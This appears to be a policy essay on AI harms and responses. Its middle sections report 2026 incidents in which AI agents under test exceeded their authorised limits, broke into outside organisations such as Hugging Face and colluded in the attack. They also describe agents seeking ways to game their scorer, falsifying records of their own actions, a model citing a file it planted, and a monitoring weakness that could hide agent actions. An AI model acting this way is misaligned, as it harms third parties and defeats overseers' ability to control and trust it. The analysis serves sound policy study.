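Training models to be accurate would not make them much less persuasive. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied. In the 2025 experiments, one form of training, which the researchers had not designed to improve accuracy, raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points and left persuasiveness almost unchanged.

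That is an argument for accuracy, because it suggests that developers could remove many falsehoods without making their models worse at honest argument. If people can't filter out false claims themselves, developers have to do it, and asking the model to be truthful isn't enough. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that models in the experiments by Lin and colleagues still made inaccurate claims when instructed to stick to the truth, and made more of them when arguing for right-wing positions. Such uneven errors could favour one side even if both sides use the same model.

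Making the AI's answers shorter and slower was the only change that reduced its persuasiveness to the level of the coached debaters. A company could impose this limit when a conversation turns to politics, but users would lose a quick source of information about the parties' policies, and the chatbot would still be as persuasive as a coached debater. That seems like a lot to give up for so little protection.

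### Access to usage data

Letting researchers see how people use chatbots could settle much of the dispute about elections, which continues largely because companies hold the records. This access would not protect any voter directly, and no experiment has tested whether it reduces harm.

Sharing whole conversations carries risks. The UK's AI Security Institute does not share most of the transcripts from the 2026 study because they often contain personal data and because somebody could use transcripts marked with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive AI. It published 24 examples, along with measurements computed from the rest.

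AI companies could do something similar by running researchers' analyses on their own servers and releasing only the totals. Before an election, researchers would want to know how many people ask about the candidates, how often the answers favour one of them and what share of the factual claims are wrong. They would also need an experiment to learn whether any of this changes votes. Consenting users would get either the usual answers or answers checked for balance, and researchers would survey both groups after polling day.

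## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test, and what was done afterwards

In 2026, AI agents undergoing tests broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in those tests. An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out many steps towards a goal. No person had chosen the victims of these break-ins, whereas a propaganda bot or a hacking campaign starts with a person who wants something from its victims. Some of the organisations waited months to hear what had happened.

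### From Hugging Face to the Medicare portal

The largest known attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an exploit-writing test, and had reduced their usual safeguards to find out what they could do. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they exceeded their authorised limits and attacked outside companies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the attack came from agents running on a research model the company never intended to release.

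Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI says the attack did not improve the agents' scores, because its scoring did not work the way they supposed.

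Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had also told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says that one of its own security alerts led it to the agents on 19 July and that it linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant.

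Other cases came out over the following weeks. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Agents had also got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring.

By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). According to California's complaint, the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Neither figure shows how serious the typical case was. An organisation might be notified because an agent had stolen its data, or because one had left a file on its website.

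### Badly run tests or a new kind of actor

The damage at Hugging Face was modest for an attack of that size. Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and passwords. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with the same access could have done far more harm, for instance by tampering with models that other companies download.

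Some experts regard the episode as an ordinary engineering failure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to words like "rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as saying that people are mistaking a badly specified reward for autonomy, in a system that was doing the task it had been given. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar account of two further incidents at outside companies that test its models, saying that the testers' configurations and controls, combined with more capable models, had let activity spread beyond the intended limits.

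OpenAI's figures support this view. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company also had software that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but made the familiar mistake of not switching it on for these tests. It estimates that the version it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By August, though, OpenAI had studied the attack and used what it learned to improve its monitoring, so the estimate may overstate how well the software would have worked at the time.

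Others see the attack as the work of a new kind of actor. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said it was probably the first time "something quite autonomous" had carried out such an attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Cotra, giving her own view in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. She and her fellow investigators found that of 533 agents active in the shared discussion during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in and a few refused. Those that joined often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but went ahead because it might help the group.

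Misconfiguration explains why the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them then worked together against a company that had nothing to do with their task. Most faulty tests just produce wrong results. But nothing in the attack suggests that the agents were hostile to people or wanted power for its own sake, since they were still trying to pass a test. Password theft is an old kind of harm, but it was new for the attacker to pick the victim, divide up the work and carry on for days without a person directing any of it.

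The simple programs behind the flash crash also did unwanted damage, but only by following their owners' trading rules. The July attack required finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, and the best models in February could barely write exploits. The attack therefore depended on a new capability as well as careless testing.

The break-in also happened before any release of the model. Staged access, refusals and identity checks control what customers can do with a model, so they did not apply here. The measures that mattered were those inside the company and those for informing outsiders of what had gone wrong.

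### Telling the victims and the public

Disclosure is the main remedy that does not interfere with AI development. It restricts nobody, and the disclosing company suffers mostly embarrassment. An organisation that knows about a break-in can change its passwords, repair the flaw and check what the intruder saw. Other AI companies can look for the same behaviour in their own tests. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts this kind of reporting among the ways a company can help society adapt, because it lets others avoid repeating a failure.

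All of this depends on acting quickly. The agents accessed the Medicare portal on 18 June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. Until then, it could not warn anyone or check for itself whether the agents had left anything behind. Hugging Face did better, mostly because it caught the intruders itself.

OpenAI knew about the German wiki for weeks and said nothing until Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026); the company denied that its lawyers had done so. OpenAI explained its silence by saying that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes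 that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months afterwards, so OpenAI was not unusually slow.

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. In the oldest case, from October 2025, a model couldn't find a source for a claim, so it uploaded a file of its own and tried to cite it. Any employee can flag an incident under the procedure, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate. OpenAI has promised to lean towards disclosure when it isn't sure a case matters, and to work out more objective criteria with other companies and regulators.

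Publishing these reports is better than waiting for a journalist to ask, but the company still decides which of its failures to disclose. It says that the six reports are individual examples and don't show how often such incidents happen. To learn whether its models are getting safer, outsiders would need something like the number of incidents per thousand hours of testing, counted the same way every quarter. Otherwise, a rising number of reports could mean worse behaviour, more testing or more honest reporting.

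### What the law requires companies to report

Two sets of rules already impose deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. Reports under the code go to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities.

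| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
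| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU periods run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved.

SB 53's deadlines would have been quick enough, but its definition of an incident is narrow. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four types:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
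- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The text of the law, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), reserves "catastrophic" for events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of that. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured. Legislators left this gap deliberately. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that they narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

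Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts checked. The agents' reasoning suggests that they meant to fool the automatic scorer and not the staff, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this deception got round OpenAI's controls. Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring a report whenever a developer loses control of an agent that then enters somebody else's system, even if nobody is hurt, so that developers and regulators can learn from harmless incidents too.

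The EU code fits the July attack better, because a break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, well within the five-day deadline. But the EU's rules apply to models on the European market, and a model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage. The AI Office has a stronger claim because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The wiki incident is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says it is neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm.

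The public can't yet tell what companies have reported under either system. California's officials may pass reports to legislators, the governor, federal officials and other agencies, but the first public summary is not due until 2027. Goodwin (2025) explains that it will contain only anonymous totals. Under both systems, reports go to a regulator, not to the organisation that the agents broke into. A developer could therefore have met every deadline and still left Medicare unwarned, unless an official passed on the warning.

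California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, eventually used subpoenas. He complains that OpenAI answered with public blog posts and redacted letters. On 16 November he sued the company for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices, asking the court to make it test its models safely. OpenAI replied that Bonta is singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has worked constructively with his office. No court has tested his claims yet, but the case may bring out more detail than any of the reporting duties has so far.

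### Evaluators and auditors inside the laboratories

Outsiders can look for what a company has missed or would rather not mention. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best example to date. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they took no payment. They corrected the impression from early accounts that the agents were mainly trying to steal the answers. But the three investigators had only six days on site, and they did not examine the earlier warnings, OpenAI's repairs or its later report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

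According to The Decoder, METR wants later investigations to go deeper and examine whether a particular stretch of training produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix addresses that cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests a quick first report on the basic facts.

Ongoing outside review would catch problems earlier. In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. A pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026, by METR and Redwood Research, had already found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes when they published in October. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill to work there may hesitate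 to insist on such checks.

Illinois will make outside safety audits compulsory for AI companies. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's law, SB 315, as the first in the country to do so. The audits start in 2028, which is a long wait when the best models are out of date within a year. Some members of Congress have proposed compulsory security audits nationwide, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

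On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board oversight committee. No court can enforce it. A company that breaks it risks bad publicity, but it already faced that risk without the accord. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because lawmakers could then base a later law on methods that already work instead of devising new ones.

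### The pauses in training

The companies also paused some of their work. After the July attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reward-based training of its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company moved resources to safety during the pause. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

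OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments and found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before restarting. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses, so the pause also helped people outside the company. It is less clear whether the pauses made the models safer. The August pause did not prevent the escape in September, although that escape did far less damage than the July attack. OpenAI also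 decided for itself when its defences were good enough to restart.

### Whether the pace has to change

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argue that measures that don't change the pace of development are not enough, because more capable systems may help build their successors and eventually escape human control, and companies need time to prepare for that. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, an agreement among companies about pace, and cooperation between countries.

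The events of July give the argument some support. OpenAI's security team closed off the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, but agents got through again the same day. Suppose a company needs six months to find and repair the weak points in its controls for a given model. If a much stronger model arrives every four months, the company will always be guarding the new model with controls it hasn't finished fixing for an older one. If a new model arrives every nine months, it has three months to spare. Better monitoring or faster disclosure can shorten the repair time, but only a slower pace lengthens the time between models. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, concedes the main point when he says he doesn't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to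 continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed".

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argue for continued rapid development, and Trump dismisses the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Huang and Trump's ally David Sacks also deny that the industry needs new laws to make its technology safe. Huang and Zuckerberg would lose money from a slowdown, but Amodei might gain from one that held back his rivals, so motives are weak evidence of who is right.

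Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, give the more substantial reply. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they argue that the world is safer if many people have powerful AI and can help build defences. They point out that society made cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, rather than by stopping people from driving. Delangue made a similar case after the attack on his company, Hugging Face, calling for every defender to have broad access to AI. Hugging Face caught the intruders without OpenAI's help, though many of the agents' runs were already ending by then.

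The comparison with cars works much better for a product on sale than for the July attack, in which a model under test broke into another company's systems. Hugging Face could not have prepared for a model whose existence OpenAI hadn't announced. Bonta adds in his complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. Simons and colleagues, who favour building resilience, also acknowledge that talk of resilience can shift responsibility to the people downstream. Altman doesn't treat resilience as a substitute for pacing, since he supported Amodei's proposal.

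A company that slows down alone may be overtaken, perhaps by a less careful one. On 4 September the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws therefore asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint limit on pace, with independent verification. This would slow development without halting it, and would need no government order if companies agreed to it voluntarily. A compulsory version would score high on Kapoor and Narayanan's test, because it would restrict every developer for harm that has mostly not happened yet. Either version would be difficult to verify. A training run is easier to hide than a product launch, and METR and Redwood have yet to confirm even the repairs that OpenAI says it made.

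## Gradual disempowerment: harm from replacing people step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government because AI takes over their roles one after another, without any attack. This harm would be indirect and might have no victim or date, unlike the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which could be reported because each had both. If it went far enough, it would also be new, because no economy or state has ever been able to do without people.

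### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people tolerably well, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century.

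Culture depends on people too, because an idea spreads only if people pay attention to it and pass it on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with their communities, but AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep it going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of text can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. This is only partly a case of culture spreading without people, since people posted the conversations.

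The next premise is that AI could replace people in all these roles. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI could do nearly any mental work better and more cheaply, people would have far fewer jobs to move to.

People could lose influence without anyone intending it, because each replacement would make sense to whoever made it. Suppose an insurer's rival starts using AI to settle claims at half the cost. The insurer has to do the same or lose customers. Students then stop training as claims handlers, so there are fewer skilled people to hire and the next insurer has more reason to switch. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

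Finally, lost influence would be hard to regain. Workers whom AI has replaced can't threaten to strike. Companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and a government that relies on their taxes will be reluctant to regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may live very comfortably but decide less and less. In "absolute disempowerment", they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them, which could end in human extinction.

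According to this argument, the harm could occur even if AI improved gradually and every system did exactly what its owner asked. Having AI refuse harmful requests and limiting access to vetted users would do little to prevent it, because requests like "settle this insurance claim" are not harmful.

Gradual disempowerment does require AI that can replace people in most roles, which doesn't exist yet. If AI did half the work, people may become more valuable in the remaining tasks, so they wouldn't be halfway to disempowerment. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages therefore wouldn't disprove the argument, which makes it hard to test early.

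### Decline with and without a crash

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent system wiping out humanity. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor. In her hypothetical 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake recordings, hacked household devices and constant surveillance have worn away people's trust in institutions and in one another.

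Gradual disempowerment doesn't require the crash that ends Kasirzadeh's scenario. People could lose their influence while the economy grew and public services worked well. Backups, emergency plans and spare hospital beds could stop a shock from turning into a collapse, but they do nothing about a decline in which nothing breaks down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment as gradual loss of control. It concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's basic needs.

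### A government that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a country's economy produces $100 billion a year. Workers earn $60 billion of it, the owners of firms earn $40 billion, and the government taxes both at 30%. Years later, AI-run firms do most of the work. Output has doubled, but wages have fallen to $20 billion.

The firms then ask for first claim on the country's electricity. This would raise profits by 5%, but power cuts elsewhere would lower wages by 10%.

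| | Before AI-run firms | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Profits | $40 billion | $180 billion |
| Tax from wages | $18 billion | $6 billion |
| Tax from profits | $12 billion | $54 billion |
| Effect of the electricity plan on tax revenue | −$1.2 billion | +$2.1 billion |

A government that cared only about money would reject the plan in the first economy and accept it in the second. It would also have less reason to educate people in the second. A training scheme that costs $1 billion a year and raises wages by 10% would bring in $1.8 billion of tax in the first economy, but only $0.6 billion in the second.

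However, there are as many voters as before, so if the power cuts make most households worse off, a government that wants to win the next election still has a good reason to refuse. Parliament could also protect people with a law that requires the government to pay half of all tax revenue to citizens in equal shares. Those payments would total $30 billion. Together with the $14 billion of wages left after tax, households would get $44 billion, slightly more than the $42 billion they took home before. The government would keep $30 billion for public services, as much as it had before.

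Nobody has lost anything on paper, but about two thirds of household income now comes from the government, which could threaten to withhold it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people have solved an economic problem by relying more heavily on the state. The law protects people only as long as judges, officials and police enforce it. One argument for passing the law early is that this would be much easier while the government still needs people's work and taxes.

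### Oil, shares and votes

States that depend on oil revenue are the closest real comparison. Kulveit and colleagues cite the theory of the "rentier state", which holds that a government with plenty of resource revenue can buy the loyalty of elites and the army instead of bargaining with taxpayers. A democracy that already has strong institutions can survive this kind of wealth. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while building up a large public fund from the proceeds. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, offices and army, and it still taxes their wages. No oil state has stopped needing its people in all of these ways at once, so the effects of replacing people with AI may be worse than anything seen in those states.

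Another objection is that people will own the AI-run firms. If the $180 billion of profits went to ordinary shareholders, falling wages would matter much less. Kulveit and colleagues respond with Millidge's (2025) argument that the English landed aristocracy owned most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect, since it is easier to buy shares in a new company than to turn fields into factories. But many people own few shares or none, and those who have lost their wages can't save up to buy them.

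Votes are a better safeguard than shares because everyone has a vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but have less influence. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them and draft their laws, and voters might get their opinions from chatbots, which can already be persuasive. I find this less convincing than their point about force. A government that ignores an election result today needs soldiers and police to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If machines did that work, the government would no longer face that risk. By this reasoning, automating the army and police endangers democracy much more than automating the tax office.

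AI might also defend people's interests. According to Koçak and colleagues, Yann LeCun expects everyone to have a personal assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter does. Kulveit and colleagues like the idea of AI "delegates" that represent people faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems. But even a faithful delegate can't create demand for its owner's work, so it won't help them get hired by a company that has no jobs for people.

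### Whether people would put up with it

People who regard AI as a normal technology expect its economic effects to take decades. Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable, so slow adoption wouldn't refute their argument, but it would give people more time to notice what was happening and object.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would object loudly. He complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their accounts only make matters worse, whereas real technologies also provoke resistance, and countries adopt them at different speeds. He adds that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could cause strikes, new political parties or conflict between countries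 long before AI can do most jobs. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to defeat it, because firms and states that keep people on at extra cost lose to those that don't. That is plausible for an insurer in a crowded market, but much less so for a school or a court, which doesn't have to compete for customers. However, Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and a violent conflict over AI could itself do great damage.

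The interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed include a similar dispute about jobs. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, such as whether a change that is good on average can justify leaving the people it harms to cope on their own. Evidence could settle the first two questions, and economists have started to collect it.

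### Young workers and the missing jobs

If AI is starting to replace people, the effect should appear first among beginners, whose work is often routine. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no general loss of jobs in American payroll records up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

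The 19% is the gap that has opened since November 2022 between young people's employment in the more exposed occupations, which has fallen by about 11%, and in the others, where it has grown by about 10%. If each group started with 100 workers, the first would now have 89 and the second 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% doesn't mean that one in five of the more exposed jobs has disappeared.

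Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work. Beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, so they are worth less to a firm whose staff work from home. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with (a rank correlation of 0.77), so a study that looks only at AI could easily attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. When analysed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall in juniors' share of new hires. By 2025, the difference between occupations well above and well below average exposure was about 5 percentage points. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable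 from zero.

The timing is also evidence against AI as the cause. Junior hiring started to fall in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also linked graduate unemployment to remote work and found that AI did not explain the rise. A working paper by Joshua Mask found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026).

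Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they control for remote work, and that it kept growing through mid-2026. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, which remote work alone wouldn't predict. But they don't claim to have shown that AI causes the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before AI was in wide use. Both explanations may be partly right. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they can't rule out that AI has since become more important, and they say their results don't exclude large effects of AI on the labour market.

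Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a large government survey to study unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026, when they look for work. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The official unemployment rate leaves out graduates who want a job but are not actively searching for one, for instance because they are moving or have only just left college. Counting them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

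This finding is consistent with the 19% gap. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and 10 who would have become programmers become nurses instead. Exposed occupations would then employ 90 and less exposed ones 110, a gap of 18%, although nobody is unemployed. Some young people's careers would have changed, to the disappointment of some of them, but this would not be mass replacement.

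Even if AI explained the whole gap, this would be weak evidence for gradual disempowerment. It would show that employers were replacing people in one kind of role, but not that those people had lost political influence. The cause still matters for policy. If remote work is to blame, better supervision would help these beginners, but taxing AI would not. Lambert and Schindler cite a study in which one office day a month made remote workers more productive.

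### Measuring influence and keeping people in decisions

Kulveit and colleagues first want to measure how much influence people still have. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. Statisticians have long measured labour's share of income, and Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford now updates its employment figures every month. The other measures barely exist. Collecting them would restrict nobody. However, it is hard to say who made a decision when a manager approves an AI's recommendation. If she approves 998 out of 1,000 recommendations, the AI may be very good or she may not be reading them. An auditor could test this by adding some bad recommendations and counting how many she rejects.

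Laws could also require a person to make certain decisions. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to face purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Such a rule can easily become a formality. An official who has to sign off 500 cases in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to evade these rules more as the cost of following them rises, and they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. It would therefore make sense to reserve such rules for a few decisions where a human refusal matters most, such as an order to fire on a crowd, and to give the people involved enough time to refuse.

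### Sharing the money and the power

Spreading ownership of AI would change who profits from it without restricting its development. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, so the idea works in practice, at least for modest sums. But governments can cut such payments. In 2016 Alaska's governor reduced the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A similar cut would be harder on people who lived mainly on an AI dividend, because they wouldn't have wages to fall back on as Alaskans did.

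A public fund would also need to acquire shares in new companies. If it owned 20% of every firm today, and firms founded later grew to 90% of the market without selling it any shares, its stake would shrink to 2% of the market. The law could require new firms above a certain size to hand over some shares, though that would amount to a tax.

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI to support people's incomes and subsidise human work. Governments already tax profits, and several top up low wages, so the proposal has precedents. Separating AI revenue from other revenue would be much harder. A hospital that uses AI to read scans still employs doctors, and its invoices don't show how much of each fee came from the AI's work. The tax would make AI more expensive to use without forbidding any use of it. It would also make the government depend on AI-run firms for its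 income, which is how the problem began in the example of the electricity plan. Money from the tax should therefore reach citizens through a right that ministers can't easily cancel.

Stronger democratic institutions would help protect such a right. Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative ways to make collective decisions, and better tools for forecasting a policy's effects. Ireland tried one form of this when an assembly of randomly chosen citizens debated abortion before the country voted in 2018 to change its constitution. Assemblies don't restrict anyone's use of AI, but they take months, and no one has shown that they could keep up with a government that issues AI-written rules every week. More direct democracy isn't automatically safer, since it gives more power to whoever can sway public opinion.

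None of these measures is a complete solution, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts their argument and thinks all the known options are horrible. That seems too gloomy about the milder measures, which would be worth having even if AI never replaced most workers. The expensive ones are harder, because a country that keeps people in jobs AI could do more cheaply may fall behind one that doesn't. The most powerful economies might then be in countries whose citizens have the least say. To prevent that, governments would have to agree on limits while they still have to answer to their own people.

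## Adaptation buffers: whether defences can be built before a capability spreads

A dangerous AI capability, such as writing exploits, can spread within months from one company's model to models that anyone can download. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposes using those months to prepare defences. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a few leading models and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do, and can fix software, stockpile protective equipment or plan for recovery.

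Toner thinks efforts to stop dangerous AI from ever spreading would become more and more intrusive and still fail, because matching a given model gets cheaper every year. She was answering people who want to stop the spread by tracking advanced chips, guarding models' parameters and building in safeguards. She agrees with them that terrorists would use such AI and that a single attack might kill thousands of people or even millions.

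### Why the cost falls

The first company to reach a new level of ability needs enormous computing power and has to pay for many failed experiments. Afterwards, researchers find more efficient training methods, chips improve, and latecomers can train their models on the leading model's answers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all this cuts the cost of reaching any given level by two-thirds every year. Matching a model that cost $900 million would then cost $300 million after one year, $100 million after two and $33 million after three. Toner says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is shorter, at a year or less.

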